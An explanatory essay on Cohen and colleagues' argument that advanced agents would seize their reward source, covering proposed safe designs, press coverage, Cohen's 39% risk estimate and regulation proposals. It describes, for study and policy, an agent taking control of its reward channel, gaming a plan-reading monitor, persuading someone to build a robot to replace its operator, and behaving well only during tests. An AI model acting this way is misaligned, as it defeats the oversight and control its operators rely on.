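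Cohen and colleagues prove that the limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. They say that current systems were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it, but that their experiment training a language model on reward suggests the results plausibly matter in practice. Cohen had noticed another problem in 2022. OpenAI set its penalty to whatever strength performed best, so he expected the penalty to weaken as reinforcement learning improved.

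The proposed replacement is the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do." The old rule may allow an action because the predictor can't rule out that the person would take it, whereas the new rule forbids an action if the predictor can't rule out that she wouldn't. The drawback is that the agent may be allowed to do very little in unfamiliar situations, which are often where people most want help.

### A predictor that does not act

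*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

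A system that only answers questions has no future reward to protect. But someone could ask it which action would most raise the woman's score, take that action, and ask again the next evening. Together, the person and the system would form a planner with the motive that the design was supposed to remove.

Cohen described a problem with using tools that read an agent's plans as a guard. Such a tool protects people if they use it only to decide when to shut the agent down, but if they build the agent to look for plans that the tool will pass, the tool becomes another obstacle for the agent to get around. For example, overseers might never give a reward above 0.9, and block any plan for which the agent's own world-model predicts a higher one. An agent built to avoid being blocked would take control of the reward channel and give itself a reward of 0.9 forever.

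If the table lists no broken assumption for a design, that design either falls outside the 2022 argument or changes something that the six assumptions don't cover.

| Design | Assumption it breaks | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | 3, for the function but not for its inputs | May resist correction | Worked in a small grid |
| Decoupled approval | None; training no longer favors tampering | People must judge actions in advance | Worked in simulated environments |
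| Preference inference | Possibly 3 | May ignore corrections | Cohen's objection unresolved |
| Pessimism | 2 | Needs a mentor and may be too cautious | Theory, with a practical relative in RAMBO |
| Quantilization | 2 | Limits ability, and fails if the imitator is unsure | Theory |
| Pure imitation | None; it does not plan for reward | Roughly human ability | First stage of training for language models |
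| Staying close to an imitator | 2, if the limit holds | Weakest in new situations | Standard for language models in 2024; proof that it can fail |
| Scientist AI | None; it does not act | People must do the acting, or build an agent around it | Proposed in 2025 |

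## How the 2022 paper was received, and its author's estimate of the risk

The 2022 paper came out in *AI Magazine* at the end of August, and by the middle of September websites were reporting that Google scientists expected AI to wipe out humanity. Later that year, Cohen estimated the risk at 39% or more in an essay. His estimate depends on his own judgments about laws, developers and agents as well as on the paper.

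### The DeepMind headlines

Much of the press interest came from Hutter's position as a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, which the paper listed alongside his university post. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, ran the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity." Other coverage went further, including *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"* (Felton, 2022), which credited a DeepMind scientist with words from a tweet by Cohen, then a student at Oxford.

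Cohen's tweet began "Under the conditions we have identified." Tangermann, in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*, kept that clause, but the version under Felton's headline left it out, which turned a conditional claim into a forecast. BGR's headline, *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind*, added "soon," although Cohen thought such agents might be 80 years away. Das (2022), in *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*, was more careful about timing. But both Das and Tangermann wrote that machines would come to break their creators' rules, whereas in the paper's argument the agent does what its creators built it to do, which is maximize a number.

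The coverage did include some of the paper's detail. Felton quoted its "crude example" of a takeover, in which an agent that can only print text persuades someone to build or steal a robot that replaces the operator and gives the agent high rewards. Tangermann repeated Cohen's qualification, from an interview with Motherboard, that in a world with infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain" what would happen. Cohen also told Motherboard that people should perhaps be more suspicious of the artificial agents they already use, and that they could reach this conclusion without his paper.

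DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove its name from the story. In a statement reported in Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, the company called the listed affiliation an "error" and said Hutter had done the work only in his university role. It declined to say whether it agreed with the paper. Cohen asked for a similar correction, but Motherboard kept the headline because its policy is to change headlines only for factual errors. The headline was accurate about where Hutter worked, but "Google and Oxford scientists" suggests a joint project, and there is no sign of one.

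Vice compared the episode to the case of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired after she co-wrote a paper criticizing large machine learning models in 2020. Google had demanded that Gebru withdraw her paper and take her name off it. Vice reports no such demand in Hutter's case.

### The sum behind the 39%

Cohen wrote his essay for the AI Worldview Prize, run by the Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The prize question was how likely AI is to ever cause an existential catastrophe, given that someone deploys human-level AI by 2070. Cohen offered to bet up to $500 against $250 that he would win money if the fund's Nick Beckstead read his work, a bet that makes sense only if he thought his chance was better than two in three. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the fund never awarded the prize.

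Cohen listed the ways people might survive "dangerously advanced AI," his term for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. Most estimates of this kind instead list the things that must go wrong. The table gives his probability for each way of surviving.

| Route to survival | Credence |
|---|---|
| Every country that matters bans dangerous agents, and governments enforce the bans | 20% |
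| A small group stops everyone else, using ordinary weapons, spyware or weaker AI | 15% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using a dangerously advanced AI that avoids the argument | 13% |
| Almost nobody runs such agents carelessly, even where it is legal | 3% |
| Careless people run them, but every agent happens to break at least one of the six assumptions | 10% |

He then adds them up:

20% + 15% + 13% + 3% + 10% = 61%

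This leaves a 39% chance that people do not survive. Cohen meant 61% as a ceiling on the chance of survival, and he made it high in two ways. First, he chose figures more hopeful than the ones he believed, though not so hopeful that he would stop arguing with someone who was more hopeful still. For example, he doubted that any existing organization had the ambition to police every well-funded programmer in the world. Yet he gave a 35% chance that some group would try and a 28% chance that one would try and succeed, which implies an 80% chance of success if a group tried.

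Second, he added the routes' probabilities as though no two routes could be open at once. If the routes were independent, the same five figures would give about a 52% chance of catastrophe. They seem more likely to be positively correlated, because a world that passes good laws probably also has more careful developers. That correlation would raise the chance further.

The 20% for laws shows how much such estimates depend on whether the conditions behind them are correlated. Cohen gave separate credences, between 50% and 90%, to thirteen conditions, mostly that a particular country passes a suitable law. If these were independent, the chance of all thirteen would be about 1 in 1,000. Cohen put that chance at 30% because he hoped countries would act together. He then estimated a two-in-three chance that governments would enforce the laws once they had them, which brings the total to 20%.

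Cohen's estimate pessimistically assumes that if anyone runs a dangerously advanced agent that satisfies all six assumptions, everyone dies. The assumptions don't guarantee that the agent expects more reward from a takeover than from compliance, and a takeover attempt may fail. If such an agent caused a catastrophe only 70% of the time, the 39% would fall to about 27%. Cohen also left out risks that would raise the figure, such as an agent that seeks power because its training went wrong. He thought it hard to be more than about 97% sure that this wouldn't happen.

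### How likely each assumption is to fail

The last route in the table depends on the assumptions failing. An assumption can hold for one agent and fail for another, so Cohen estimated how likely each was to fail for at least a given share of the extremely advanced agents that careless people run. For Assumption 2, he gave a 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of these agents and a 5% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

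| Assumption | Cohen's credence that it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 (forms hypotheses as well as people do) | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2 (weighs the costs and benefits of learning) | 40% for at least 40%; 10% for at least 80%; 5% for at least 90% |
| 3 (no large bias against the proximal model) | 25% for at least 35%; 10% for at least 75%; 3% for at least 90% |
| 4 (testing costs little) | 30% for at least 30%; 10% for at least 70%; 3% for at least 90% |
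| 5 (a takeover is possible) | 15% for at least 10% |
| 6 (the more capable player wins) | 5% for at least 1% |
| At least one of the six | 10% for every agent |

Assumption 2 gets the highest credence that it will fail, partly because developers already keep language models close to a model that imitates people, which may break the assumption unintentionally. Sealing an agent in a room would break Assumption 5, but Cohen expected few developers to go to that trouble unless the law required it.

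People survive by this route only if every agent violates at least one assumption. If each assumption fails for the smallest share in its row, and the failures are independent, 23% of agents still satisfy all six. Even if Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 each fail for 90% of agents, about 1 agent in 1,200 satisfies all six, and one such agent may be enough. Every agent could more easily violate an assumption if the failures had a common cause, such as the whole industry copying one safe design.

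The final 10%, for the chance that every careless agent would break an assumption, matters more than any other figure in the table, because each point added to it takes a point off the risk. The other four routes total 51%, so a reader who raised the 10% to 49% would get a minimum risk of zero from Cohen's sum. Someone who accepts Turner's view that training rarely produces agents that aim at reward might well choose a figure that high. Cohen's long appendix on why other safety proposals fail hardly affects the total, since he says a reader who rejects it entirely should raise the fourth route only from 3% to 5%.

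### What readers made of the essay

The first complaints on the forum where Cohen posted his essay were about its appeal to peer review. He had told readers short of time that professional computer scientists had "certified" the paper's argument as valid. One reader said this put them off reading further, and another found it misleading. Cohen answered that reviewers look for validity, though they sometimes make mistakes, and he offered to bet on a survey of computer scientists. His main opponent, who had reviewed papers, replied that reviewers seldom check proofs closely or run code, that authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal, and that journals almost never retract papers with known mistakes.

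Cohen has defended peer review more generally. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*), Cohen grants most of the usual criticisms and asks what would work better. A reader replied that an institution's survival doesn't show that it is good at finding the truth.

Reviewers can vouch at most for the paper's reasoning. Cohen's 39% estimate of the risk also depends on his credences, which nobody had reviewed. A reader pointed out that the original title of his essay suggested they had been, and Cohen changed it.

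Readers also doubted individual credences. One of the thirteen conditions about laws, given a 50% chance, was that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber would find nowhere he wanted to live that allowed him to build dangerously advanced AI, or would retire first. A reader found this hard to reconcile with the 90% chance that the EU would pass a ban. The reader took Cohen to expect that Schmidhuber would succeed within about twenty years if no law stopped him, which would leave the EU little time. Cohen replied that the condition concerned only what the law would allow, and that his real figure for the EU was much lower than 90%. The reader also worried that naming researchers who are relatively unconcerned about the risks would make them defensive.

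Another reader thought that listing routes to survival, instead of steps to disaster, could itself change the estimate. If six independent conditions are each 80% likely, all six hold about 26% of the time. The risk is then 26% if disaster needs all six and 74% if survival does, although each condition seems equally uncertain in both cases. Cohen's five routes are alternatives, so their probabilities add up and the effect largely doesn't apply. But his thirteen conditions about laws all have to hold, and there the effect would be severe if he had not assumed that countries would act together.

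Another reader used Cohen's argument against his own example of unfamiliar video games. If a capable reward maximizer would seize the source of its score, it would stop playing, and an agent that simply liked playing well would play better. The reader concluded that competence at games doesn't require an agent to aim at reward. Cohen replied that competent play in varied games amounts to aiming at reward. That is true only while the agent can do nothing except play. Once it can reach the machinery behind the score, the two agents behave differently, and the developers would prefer the one that keeps playing.

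The essay also had defenders. One reader was disappointed by the negative comments and said the paper and essay made the classic arguments for extinction risk much more rigorous. The reader did not expect them to change anyone's overall estimate of the risk much, but thought they raised the lowest estimate a careful person could defend, and planned to cite the paper to people who would not give such arguments the benefit of the doubt.

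That seems a fair account of the paper, but a less fair one of the 39%. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues generally that numbers like these can make speculation look like measurement. It is not about Cohen's calculation, but the calculation is open to the same objection, since none of its five figures comes from data. The calculation is more useful as a list of the judgments a reader would have to change to reach a different answer.

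### Use in policy

Cohen and Hutter wanted governments to act on the argument from the start. In the article that The Decoder republished, they suggested banning artificial agents that use extensive computation for long-term planning in environments that include people. They warned armies that such an agent would make a poor weapon, because a weapon has to be controllable as well as destructive. They also thought persuasion might work, because few groups were trying to build advanced agents of this kind. Cohen told the University of Oxford that it might be time to act, while such agents were still hypothetical.

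In January 2023 Cohen and Osborne gave their evidence to the House of Commons committee. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen wrote that he had got two British MPs "onside this week," but did not name them or say what they had agreed to.

Ismail's game-theory paper from September 2022 bears on Assumption 6 but doesn't cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. Its proof depends on people being able to read the AI's program, so Ismail recommends making research on such AI widely accessible and setting strict rules against copying human brains digitally. Open research would also help careless people build the agents that Cohen wants to ban, so a government would have to decide which danger is greater.

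Cohen planned to move from Oxford to Berkeley to work with Stuart Russell, according to Hear This Idea. In 2024 the two of them, with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in *Science*. They argued that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them, because testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent capable enough to be dangerous could also behave well during a test. The argument's main weakness as science is that good behavior fits it as well as bad, and the paper makes this a reason to regulate before anyone has seen harm. A government that accepts this reasoning needs a way other than testing to tell when a ban is no longer necessary.

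Cohen also co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio led. Its passage on reward tampering keeps the core of the 2022 argument. The 2022 paper recommended designing agents that break its assumptions, but the 2025 paper recommends Scientist AI, which is not an agent.
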